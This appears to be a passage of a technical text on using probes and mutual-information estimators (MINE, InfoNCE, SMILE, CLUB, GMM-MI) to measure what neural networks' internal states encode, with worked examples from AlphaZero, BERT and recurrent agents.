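In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a network's state encodes linguistic structure, or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, since in terms of information there is no difference. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, disagreed, and made their case by rearranging the equation behind the bound:

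cross-entropy = H(F) − I(F;Z) + E[D( p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z) )]

H(F) is the same for every state and probe, so a low cross-entropy can come from a state with a lot of information about the feature or from a probe whose probabilities are close to the true ones. In the door example, the 80% probe on the original unit has a cross-entropy of 0.52 bits, and so does a perfect probe on a worse unit that agrees with the door about 88% of the time.

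Pimentel and colleagues are right if the overseer wants a lower bound on the mutual information. However much a probe learns, its expected cross-entropy on new situations cannot fall below H(F|Z), so the resulting estimate cannot, in expectation, exceed the information in the state. Zhu and Rudzicz's point matters when the overseer ranks layers or networks, because the part of the cross-entropy due to the probe's own error may differ between them.

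Their recommended remedy is a control. Hewitt and Liang's version trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, while Pimentel and colleagues' version trains it on the real labels but with a degraded state. In both cases the researcher subtracts the real result from the control result. Zhu and Rudzicz show that, measured in cross-entropy, the two methods have nearly the same error. If the random labels have the same frequencies as the real ones and no relation to the state, then

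control cross-entropy − real cross-entropy = I(F;Z) − (gap on the real labels) + (gap on the random labels)

If the probe fits the real and random labels equally well, the gaps cancel and the difference equals the true mutual information. Nobody can check this, because both gaps contain unknown distributions. The difference is also no longer a lower bound, because it exceeds the true mutual information when the probe fits the random labels worse than the real ones.

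Zhu and Rudzicz tested how far the two controls agree by training probes for parts of speech in English, French and Spanish, with more than 10,000 combinations of settings. The rank correlations between the controls were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, respectively. These are weak by ordinary standards, but Zhu and Rudzicz report that the criteria "highly agree" because they compared them with the correlations between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same control, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. The experiment is perhaps better evidence that accuracy and cross-entropy select different probes than that the two controls agree.

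### Turning an error rate into bits

Many papers report only how often a probe is wrong. Fano's inequality converts that error rate into a bound on mutual information. Suppose a probe guesses one of k values and is wrong a fraction e of the time. Someone who has the guess and wants the true value first needs to know whether the guess is wrong, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, picking out the right value from the other k − 1 takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits. The uncertainty left after seeing the state cannot exceed this total, and therefore

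I(F;Z) ≥ H(F) − h(e) − e log₂(k − 1)

*Quantum information theory* gives the formal proof, which doesn't require the values to be equally common. Statisticians more often use the inequality in the opposite direction, as *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) does, to show that any method with too little information must make many errors.

Pimentel and colleagues published both error rates and cross-entropies, so their results can serve as a check. For English parts of speech there were 16 tags with an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe on BERT was right 95% of the time. Then h(0.05) ≈ 0.29 and 0.05 × log₂ 15 ≈ 0.20, and

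I(F;Z) ≥ 3.61 − 0.29 − 0.20 ≈ 3.13 bits

The measured cross-entropy was 0.23 bits, which gives a lower bound of 3.38 bits. This puts the readability of the tags at 94% or more, compared with 87% or more from Fano's inequality. The Fano bound is a quarter of a bit lower because it discards the probe's probabilities and assumes the least informative pattern of errors.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) works out when that assumption is accurate. If all values are equally common, Fano's inequality gives the exact information in the probe's guess when the error rate is the same for every guess and all wrong values are equally likely. Real probes confuse some pairs of values much more than others. Using the probe's full confusion matrix recovers part of the information this loses. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error*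 (2016) describes using the matrix as a widespread practice and warns that Fano's bound can be "a vast underestimate".

With many classes, even a mediocre probe can give a large lower bound on mutual information. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover which of about 50 words a prompt had assigned to a variable, on trials where the language model itself had answered with the wrong word. The probe was right 73.9% of the time, against a chance level of 2%. If the words were equally common, this accuracy implies at least 3.4 bits of mutual information out of a possible 5.6.

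Karim and colleagues also take the inequality to mean that high error implies low information. This doesn't follow, because the inequality gives only a lower bound on the information. The door unit is a counterexample, since it is wrong 90% of the time yet carries 0.53 bits.

For rare features, the conversion often gives no useful lower bound. If the door is open 1% of the time and a probe errs on 10% of situations, the formula gives 0.08 − 0.47, which is negative. If a paper reports an error rate without the class frequencies, H(F) is unknown, and assuming equal frequencies can inflate the result.

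### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) applied probes on a large scale to AlphaZero, an agent that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The study examined only the network.

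Some of the concepts, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, were components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including whether the player is in check, has both bishops or could capture the opponent's queen. Every concept was a computable function of the position, so the labels could be generated automatically.

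They took 100,000 games from a database of human play, removed duplicate positions and recorded the network's activations. Most training sets had 100,000 positions, and the test sets had 30,000. They balanced the positive and negative examples for yes/no concepts. They sampled positions rather than whole games, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets. Each probe was linear, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. They trained separate probes for every concept, at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points during its million training steps.

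The results are in accuracy and explained variance, not bits. For yes/no concepts, the score is accuracy, rescaled so that 50% counts as zero. For the rest, it is r², the fraction of the concept's variance that the probe predicts. If perfect accuracy counts as one, a rescaled accuracy of 0.8 means 90% correct, which implies at least 0.53 bits on the balanced positions by Fano's inequality. An r² of 0.75 implies at least one bit by the formula −½ log₂(1 − r²), but only if the concept's values follow a bell curve. The two kinds of score are therefore not comparable, even though both have a maximum of one.

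For many concepts, probes did badly on the raw input and on the untrained network, and often at every depth until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose steeply through the early blocks and levelled off around the tenth. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer version of the study, reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score.

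Mutual information cannot have risen with depth, because the position already determines every concept and processing cannot add information. The gap between the true mutual information and the best linear probe's estimate narrowed instead, so McGrath and colleagues interpret their scores as information becoming accessible to a linear probe.

Some concepts did not follow the pattern. Scores for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept rising through the whole network. Stockfish's measure of threats first became easier to predict during training, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. Stockfish's measure of "imbalance" was readable in early blocks but not in the last one.

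McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 outliers where the probe was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured in an exchange. They suspect that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead in such exchanges, whereas Stockfish leaves that to its search. If so, part of the probe's error came from a difference between the two systems' definitions of a good position, and a low score for the probe would not have meant that the network had missed something.

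Evidence that doesn't come from the probes also supports the timing. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and the version at 32,000 a solid one, and that king safety improved later. A model that predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from the Stockfish concepts gave a similar order. Material had weight early, king safety, mobility and threats gained most of their weight from 32,000 steps onwards, and imbalance had almost no weight.

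McGrath and colleagues caution that the probe scores measure correlation, so a concept that a probe can predict need not affect the network's output. In the longer version of the paper, they add that a probe may pick up something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself, and that no clear threshold separates concepts the network represents from those it doesn't. They also took the plateau after the tenth block as a sign that their list of concepts mostly described the earlier layers. Most of the patterns they extracted from later layers without labels remained unexplained. A follow-up, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

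## Other variational estimators and how far samples can go

A probe suits features with a short list of possible values. The probe gives each value a probability, and the overseer calculates the entropy H(F) by counting how often each value occurs. Neither step works well for a rich feature. For example, an overseer might ask how much information a robot's memory contains about the correct estimate of the robot's position, where the estimate is a list of probabilities, one for every place the robot could be. These lists vary continuously, so counting cannot give their entropy, and a probe would have to model a distribution over distributions. Images and sentences pose similar problems.

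Other estimators replace the probe with a critic, which takes a state and a feature value and returns a score for how well the two go together. The critic doesn't have to output probabilities, and the calculation doesn't need H(F).

### Matched and shuffled pairs

Matched pairs, which combine the state and the feature value recorded in the same situation, follow the joint distribution p(f, z). Shuffled pairs, which combine the state from one situation with the feature value from another, follow p(f) p(z). Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions, so the better a critic can tell matched pairs from shuffled ones, the more mutual information there must be.

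Poole and colleagues derive the critic bounds from the Barber–Agakov bound. Any critic T(f, z) defines a probe:

q(f|z) = p(f) e^T(f,z) / c(z)

Here c(z) is the average of e^T(f,z) over randomly drawn feature values, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting this probe into the Barber–Agakov bound produces a term E[ln p(F)], which cancels H(F) and leaves

I(F;Z) ≥ E_matched[T] − E[ln c(Z)]

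The entropy has gone, but c(z) needs a separate average for every state. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of ln c(Z) is never more than the logarithm of the average of c(Z), and that average is simply e^T averaged over shuffled pairs. This gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(F;Z) ≥ E_matched[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

Since ln x is never more than x/e, the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound follows:

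I(F;Z) ≥ E_matched[T] − E_shuffled[e^(T−1)]

Both bounds rise when matched pairs score higher and fall when shuffled pairs score higher. They use natural logarithms, so the results are in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

The robot's door unit agrees 90% of the time with a door that is open half the time. A crude critic might give a score T of 1 when unit and door agree and 0 when they don't. Its average score on matched pairs is 0.9. Half of the shuffled pairs agree by chance, so e^T averages (e + 1)/2 ≈ 1.86 on them. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is then 0.9 − ln 1.86 ≈ 0.28 nats, or 0.40 bits, and the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound is 0.9 − 1.86/e ≈ 0.22 nats, or 0.31 bits. The best critic is the logarithm of p(f, z) / (p(f) p(z)), which is ln 1.8 for agreement and ln 0.2 for disagreement. With this critic, the Donsker–Varadhan bound equals the true mutual information of 0.53 bits. The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan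 bound reaches the same value when 1 is added to each of the best critic's scores.

*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) introduced MINE, an estimator whose critic is a neural network. At each training step, MINE draws a small batch of matched pairs, shuffles it to get mismatched ones, evaluates the Donsker–Varadhan formula and adjusts the critic to raise the result. On pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, whose mutual information has an exact formula, MINE's estimates were closer to the true value than those of an older method based on distances between neighbouring samples. Belghazi and colleagues preferred the Donsker–Varadhan formula because, for any fixed critic, its value is at least as high as that of the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan formula.

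Poole and colleagues point out that MINE's estimate, though higher, is neither a lower nor an upper bound. With a finite batch, the average of e^T is correct in expectation, but its logarithm is too low in expectation, and subtracting it biases the estimate upward. The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan formula takes no logarithm of an average, so its expected value on fresh data stays below the true mutual information. Poole and colleagues suggest training a critic as MINE does but using a bound of this kind for the final figure.

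### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE, which Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, works like a multiple-choice test. It takes K matched pairs and, for each state, compares the score of the correct feature value with the average score of all K feature values in the batch:

I(F;Z) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σᵢ ln ( e^T(fᵢ,zᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(fⱼ,zᵢ) ) ) ]

The estimate varies much less from batch to batch than the two bounds above, but it can't exceed log K. The correct value's score also appears in the denominator, which limits the ratio to at most K. A batch of 1,024 caps the estimate at 10 bits, and each further bit requires doubling the batch.

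The estimate starts to fall short before it reaches the ceiling. Suppose a chess program's state identifies a piece's square perfectly, which is six bits of information. With a batch of 64, the ceiling is also six bits, but some positions in the batch share a square by chance and no critic can separate them, so the best critic gives about 5.2 bits on average. With a batch of 1,024, it gives 5.95 bits.

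Large batches take a lot of computation, because scoring every state against every feature value in a batch of K takes K² evaluations. Splitting the critic into two networks, one for states and one for feature values, and multiplying their outputs reduces this to 2K passes through a network but restricts the functions the critic can express. Poole and colleagues also built a family of bounds between InfoNCE and the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound, with a setting α that raises the ceiling to log(K/α) but increases the variance. None of the estimators they tested had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch small.

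### Why critics fail at high values

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, traced the variance to the shuffled average. Suppose a state identifies exactly one of M equally common feature values. A shuffled pair then matches with probability 1/M, and the best critic makes e^T equal to M for matching pairs and zero for all others. The correct average is therefore one, but if M is a million, the average over a batch of 1,000 shuffled pairs will nearly always be zero and very occasionally be 1,000.

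Song and Ermon prove that something similar happens in general. Even with the best possible critic, the variance of the shuffled average over n pairs is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information in nats. The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimate inherits this variance directly, and MINE inherits it when n is large. With 1,000 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.05 bits when the true value is one bit, about 1.5 bits when it is ten, and about 47 bits when it is twenty. A worse critic can have a smaller variance, but then the bound is looser.

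Song and Ermon also proposed three self-consistency tests, which don't require knowing the true mutual information. An estimator should return zero for independent variables. Adding a processed copy of a variable should leave the estimate unchanged. Two independent copies of a problem should give twice the estimate of one. They ran these tests on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with a whole image as one variable and its top few rows as the other.

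The critic-based estimators, including MINE and InfoNCE, passed the independence test, but MINE failed the processing test on the digits. All of them failed the doubling test unless the second variable had very few rows. With many rows, their estimates for two images were barely higher than for one. An alternative that fits separate models to the joint and individual distributions gave estimates that almost exactly doubled, but it failed the independence test. Because of the doubling failure, an overseer comparing layers could give two layers the same score even if one had twice as much information about a rich feature.

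Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits the influence of the lucky shuffled pairs:

E_matched[T] − ln E_shuffled[ clip(e^T, e^−τ, e^τ) ]

The clip function replaces values below e^−τ with e^−τ and values above e^τ with e^τ. A small τ reduces the variance but can add bias. On Gaussian variables, SMILE had nearly a hundred times less variance than the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan estimator at a similar bias. Clipping very large values makes the subtracted term smaller, so SMILE's estimate can exceed the true mutual information. SMILE also failed the doubling test, as the other estimators did.

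### What N samples can guarantee

A better critic might seem to be the answer, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that part of the problem affects every method. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a number that, whatever the distribution, is no higher than the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. If N is at least 50, then with probability at least 96% the number it returns is no more than

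2 ln N + 5 nats

This limit holds even if the true mutual information is thousands of bits. It is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million, and doubling the number of samples adds only two bits.

The proof relies on rare values that the sample doesn't reveal. Mutual information never exceeds the feature's entropy, so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. Suppose a feature has a very large number of rare values, almost none of which appears twice in a sample of N. A second feature can have the same common values but spread the remaining probability evenly over some multiple of N² values. By the birthday paradox calculation, a sample of N will usually contain no repeats among these values either. The two features therefore produce samples with the same pattern of repeats, although the second has an entropy of at most 2 ln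 N plus a constant. A method that is reliable for the second feature must return a low number for it, and because the samples don't distinguish the two features, it must return a low number for the first as well.

This limit matters little for a concept worth only a few bits. "The door is open" has at most one bit of entropy, far below the 27-bit limit for 1,000 samples, and if both of its values are reasonably common, each appears hundreds of times in a sample that size. For such a concept, the quality of the probe matters more than the number of samples. The limit does matter for a long list of concepts measured together. Fifty independent yes/no concepts could carry 50 bits, which is more than can be guaranteed from even a million samples without further assumptions.

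Knowing something about the distribution removes the obstacle. If the overseer sets fifty switches in a simulator by independent coin flips, H(F) is 50 bits by construction, and the overseer only needs to estimate the probe's cross-entropy. McAllester and Stratos show that the error in this kind of estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, provided the model never assigns a probability too close to zero. An overseer who controls the environment can therefore guarantee much larger values of mutual information than one who only observes it.

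McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the original MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate. The proof misapplied a standard inequality, and the corrected sample size grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

As a practical alternative, they propose fitting one model to F alone and another to F given Z, then subtracting the second cross-entropy from the first. The probe procedure does the same thing, except that counting replaces the first model when the feature has few values. This "difference of entropies" has no guarantee in either direction, because an error in the first model raises the estimate and an error in the second lowers it. McAllester and Stratos compared it with other estimators on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, using batches of 128. Converted to bits, the results were:

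| Estimator | True value 6.0 | True value 26.6 | True value 153.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan | 2.9 | 13.3 | 72.8 |
| MINE | 3.7 | 13.5 | 49.9 |
| Difference of entropies | 6.0 | 26.5 | 150.3 |

InfoNCE cannot estimate more than seven bits, the logarithm of its batch size. The comparison makes every method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers tuned each one using the true answer, and the winning models were simple distributions well suited to Gaussian data. On real text, the difference-of-entropies estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English–German translations. For shuffled pairs, where the true value should be zero, it gave about −2.5 bits in both cases. An error of that size hardly matters for whole articles but would make the estimate useless for a yes/no concept, which carries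 at most one bit.

### Showing that information is absent

Sometimes an overseer wants a low score. For example, the overseer of a hiring system might want to show that the system's internal state contains no information about an applicant's sex. A lower bound can't show this, because another critic might detect information that the best one so far missed. Failing to detect any with more critics makes its absence more plausible but doesn't prove it.

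Proof requires an upper bound. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, offer one that again compares matched and shuffled pairs:

I(F;Z) ≤ E_matched[log p(F|Z)] − E_shuffled[log p(F|Z)]

This upper bound was designed for training networks to carry less information about a chosen variable, since pushing down a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the mutual information falls. It is exact only when the two variables are independent, and otherwise it can be very loose. For the door unit it gives 1.27 bits, although the true value is 0.53 bits and the mutual information can't exceed the door's entropy of one bit.

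The bigger difficulty is that the formula requires the true probabilities p(F|Z), which the overseer doesn't know. Cheng and colleagues replace them with a trained model q, such as a probe, and acknowledge that the result may no longer be an upper bound. They prove that it either remains an upper bound or differs from the true mutual information by less than the average divergence from p to q. This guarantee helps only if the overseer knows that the probe is nearly perfect. Suppose a state contains a full bit about the door in a form the probe can't use, so the probe learns to answer "50% open" every time. The matched and shuffled averages are then equal, and the supposed upper bound is zero.

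Poole and colleagues describe upper bounds that hold for networks, such as variational autoencoders, that add random noise of a known kind to their internal state. The probability of each state given the input is then known, so one can bound the information the state carries about the whole input. By the data-processing inequality, the same bound applies to any concept that affects the state only through the input. To rule out a yes/no concept, however, the total information about the input would have to be well below one bit, which would leave the network with almost no information about anything.

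### Error bars and recent benchmarks

*A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2023) introduces GMM-MI, an estimator for the simpler case of one unit and one measured quantity. GMM-MI fits the joint distribution with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, adding components until the fit to held-out data stops improving. It then resamples the data many times, refits the mixture each time and calculates the mutual information from each fit. The mean of these values is the estimate, and their standard deviation is the error bar. For a feature with discrete values, GMM-MI fits a separate mixture to the unit's activations for each value.

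With only 200 samples from three distributions whose mutual information is known exactly, GMM-MI gave estimates close to the true values in about a second. In 500 repetitions at each of three sample sizes, its average error was much smaller than its error bar, and the error bars shrank in proportion to 1/√N, as expected. Resampling can cause large errors with other estimators. KSG, a standard method based on the distances between neighbouring samples, treated duplicates in the resampled data as fine structure and overestimated the mutual information fourfold. MINE avoided this error but took about a hundred times as long as GMM-MI.

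Piras and colleagues then used the method to interpret trained networks. One was a variational autoencoder with six units, trained on computer-generated images that varied in shape, scale, orientation and the colours of the floor, wall and object. Four units each carried information about a single factor, and the other two mixed shape and scale. Those two shared 0.04 ± 0.01 nats of information, while every other pair shared less than 0.0001. In a network trained on about 7,000 spectra, mostly of stars, one of the 128 units tracked how fast a star moves towards or away from Earth, and another mixed its temperature with its mass.

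The error bars help show whether a difference between two units is more than chance, but they account only for the limited sample, not for a mixture that fits the data badly. Because Piras and colleagues tested the units one at a time, their results would also miss cases like the staircase light's two switches.

Newer estimators can measure more of the information in rich features. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) modifies InfoNCE and tests the result on Gaussian data, handwritten digits and a language model's internal representations of film reviews. It used batches of 64, which would limit ordinary InfoNCE to six bits, yet its estimator followed the true value more closely than competing estimators did from two to ten bits. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) focuses on detecting when an estimate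 fails. It repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data to reveal any drift with sample size, and it reports confidence intervals, which few estimators provide.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators on problems with known answers and found that none was best on all of them. Methods based on neighbouring samples were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Critic-based methods coped with many dimensions and small samples when the mutual information was low, but their estimates levelled off when it was high. Methods based on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, handled high values best, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little. All the estimators had difficulty with high values in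 low dimensions, partly because of numerical precision. For two Gaussian variables that share about 9.5 bits, an error of one millionth in their correlation is enough to spoil the estimate.

For an overseer, the most useful result from Foresti and colleagues is that compressing data can make critic-based estimators accurate. They paired images of the same class, so that each pair shared a known amount of information. The estimators failed completely on raw photographs but were accurate to within 0.03 nats after another network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers. An overseer can likewise compress a layer's activations before estimating. By the data-processing inequality, a valid lower bound for the compressed activations is also valid for the full layer, although it misses whatever the compression discards. When one uninformative outcome dominated the benchmark's data, estimators tended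 not to learn the rare, informative part of the distribution, which biased their results. Estimates for rare concepts may be biased in the same way.

### Beliefs in the memory of recurrent agents

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) applied MINE to a feature too rich for an ordinary probe. They studied agents that see only part of their environment and have to remember the rest. The feature was the belief, which is the correct probability distribution over the environment's true state given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that knew the belief could act optimally without remembering anything else. The internal state was the memory of a recurrent network, which the agent updates at every step. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to predict future reward and repeatedly estimated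 the mutual information between the memory and the belief during training. None of the networks received the belief as an input or a training target.

One task was a T-shaped maze. The first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down from the junction at the end of a long corridor, and the agent has to remember this until it reaches the junction. With a corridor of length 50, reward and mutual information both rose during training, with a correlation of 0.82. No network with less than five bits of mutual information achieved the maximum reward. With a corridor of length 100, the correlation was 0.53 and the threshold was again five bits. When the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, the correlation was 0.55, and the best agents had at least 4.5 bits.

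The maze also allows a check on MINE. When movement is reliable, the belief always identifies the true condition with certainty. The shorter maze has 102 possible conditions, and an optimal agent visits them equally often, so the belief has log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits of entropy. MINE's estimates for the best agents were about 6.5 bits. In the longer maze, the entropy was 7.66 bits and the estimates for the best agents were about 7.0. MINE's lack of a guarantee therefore did little harm here, and it could comfortably estimate values this large.

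In the other task, an agent climbed a mountain while receiving only noisy readings of its altitude. The belief was continuous, so the researchers represented it as a set of possible positions and used a critic that ignores their order. The correlation between mutual information and reward was 0.59, and it was 0.60 in a harder version where the agent also didn't know which way it was facing. In the harder version, reward rose sharply as mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. The researchers had no independent figure for the belief's entropy in these tasks, so they couldn't check the estimates against one.

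A network can pass the five-bit threshold without remembering which way to turn, because the direction accounts for only one bit. The other 5.67 bits in the shorter maze are about the agent's position, which is useful to track because a distant reward is worth less than a near one. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the treasure's direction would score 5.67 bits and go the wrong way half the time. An overseer who wants to know whether the network remembers the direction would learn more from a one-bit probe for it than from the total.

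Another possible problem is that each agent's own behaviour determined the situations in the sample. An agent that gets stuck near the start visits few positions, which lowers the belief's entropy and limits the score however good the agent's memory is. Lambrechts and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the measurement with random actions mixed in. The mutual information was lower when the actions were more random, but it still rose during training even when every action was random, so that the agent's skill could not affect where it went.

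They also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the networks' information about the relevant part of the belief rose and their information about the irrelevant part fell. Both quantities kept changing long after the agent had learned to act optimally in the maze. But with four irrelevant variables, the memory still carried more bits about the irrelevant part than about the relevant part, because the irrelevant part had much more entropy.

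## Information that is present but hard to read

Suppose two robots each have 128 binary units, one of which records whether a door is open. The door is open half the time. The first robot stores the units as they are, while the second encrypts all 128 with a standard cipher and a fixed secret key, then stores the result. Anyone with the key can undo the encryption, so both states carry exactly one bit of information about the door. An overseer can read whether the door is open directly from the first robot's state. Without the key, the second robot's state looks random, and a probe would do no better than chance on new situations.

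Mutual information has a serious problem as a measure of interpretability, because a state designed to be unreadable can get the maximum score. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an internal state that consists only of a number, with a different number for every possible sentence. The number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's internal state does, although BERT's state is far more useful for predicting the property.

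The data-processing inequality also implies that if mutual information measured interpretability, no layer could be more interpretable than the robot's raw camera image, even a layer that turns the pixels into something like "door open".

### Layers that all score the same

In language models, the layers stay at this ceiling. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives different prompts different internal states. The distance between two prompts' final states is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. This strong form of smoothness means that the distance is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of landing in. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the two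 states differ. They then show that training by gradient descent cannot move the parameters into that set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Exceptions require a deliberate choice, such as giving two words the same vector or rounding the activations.

Every layer of such a model, trained or untrained, therefore holds all the information in the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the exact text from the states at a single layer. Their algorithm works from left to right, appending each word in the vocabulary in turn to the text recovered so far until one reproduces the recorded state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same task, notes that there is only one correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. An overseer who relied on mutual information would give every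 layer the same score for any given property of the prompt.

The information a state carries about the whole input is no more useful. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reports that in a deterministic network, this information is infinite if the input is continuous and equals the input's entropy if the input is discrete, whatever the network's parameters. It is infinite in the continuous case because a continuous activation can reveal the input to any number of decimal places. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves the continuous case for any network that is continuous somewhere on its domain. Information about a yes/no concept, however, can't exceed one bit.

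Researchers had reported that networks first gain information about their input during training and then lose it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that the true mutual information could not have changed. The apparent loss came from sorting activations into bins. As training proceeds, inputs with the same label produce increasingly similar states, which fall into the same bins. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) also concludes that such estimates measure the geometry of the states rather than their information. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives students the same warning.

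One remedy is to add random noise to every unit's output. The information about the input then becomes finite and depends on the parameters. In noisy networks, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report a real loss of this information during training, caused by the same clustering. Noise works because it breaks the invariance, since shrinking an activation now makes it harder to distinguish from the noise. In effect, it limits how precisely anyone can read the state. But it does little about encryption. If the second robot's units are clearly on or off, a small amount of noise leaves the encrypted state intact, and the score stays at one bit.

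### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel and colleagues equate probing with estimating mutual information, so they argued for using the most accurate probe. They also proved that if BERT gives every word in every sentence a different state, its states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence. A perfect probe would therefore teach a researcher about language but not about BERT. They accepted this consequence, calling it "a cynical statement" because it makes the search for syntax in BERT's states pointless if mutual information is the measure.

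They tried to rescue something by comparing each state with a simplified version of itself. A *control function* c discards part of the state, for example everything except which word it belongs to. The gain is the information that goes missing:

gain = I(F;Z) − I(F;c(Z)) = I(F;Z | c(Z))

The last expression is the information the state provides about the feature once c(Z) is known. The gain can't be negative, but its estimate can, if the probe on the full state has the larger error. Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for parts of speech in eleven languages, using two fixed representations of each word: its fastText vector and a "one-hot" code that only identifies the word. Five of the languages show the range of results (all figures are in bits):

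| Language | Cross-entropy, BERT | Cross-entropy, fastText | Cross-entropy, one-hot | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

BERT had a positive gain over fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, was 9% of the entropy of the part-of-speech tags. This is partly because most words have only one usual part of speech, so knowing the word removes most of the uncertainty about its tag. The researchers also tried dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, and depend more on context. BERT had a positive gain in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits in English, which was still only 12% of the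 entropy of the labels.

The table also illustrates the objection. In principle, a fastText vector and a one-hot code both identify the word and nothing else, so they have the same mutual information with the part of speech. In Tamil, however, the probes' cross-entropies differ by 1.1 bits. The Tamil training set had only about 6,300 words of text, and fastText gives related words similar vectors, so a probe can make a sensible guess about a word that wasn't in the training set, which it can't do with one-hot codes. The entire difference comes from how easily a probe can use the information, which mutual information doesn't measure. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop arguing about the size of probes and find a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

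### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues for limiting the probe's power. If a state preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so high accuracy alone reveals little about the state.

Their test was to give the same probe a task that has nothing to do with language. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn this *control task* only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task "selectivity". (It is unrelated to the selectivity of single units for concepts.) They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

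| Probe | Real tags, % | Control task, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and over 21 points on the nonsense task. Hewitt and Liang take this to mean that its small advantage on the real task may come from its own power as a probe. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

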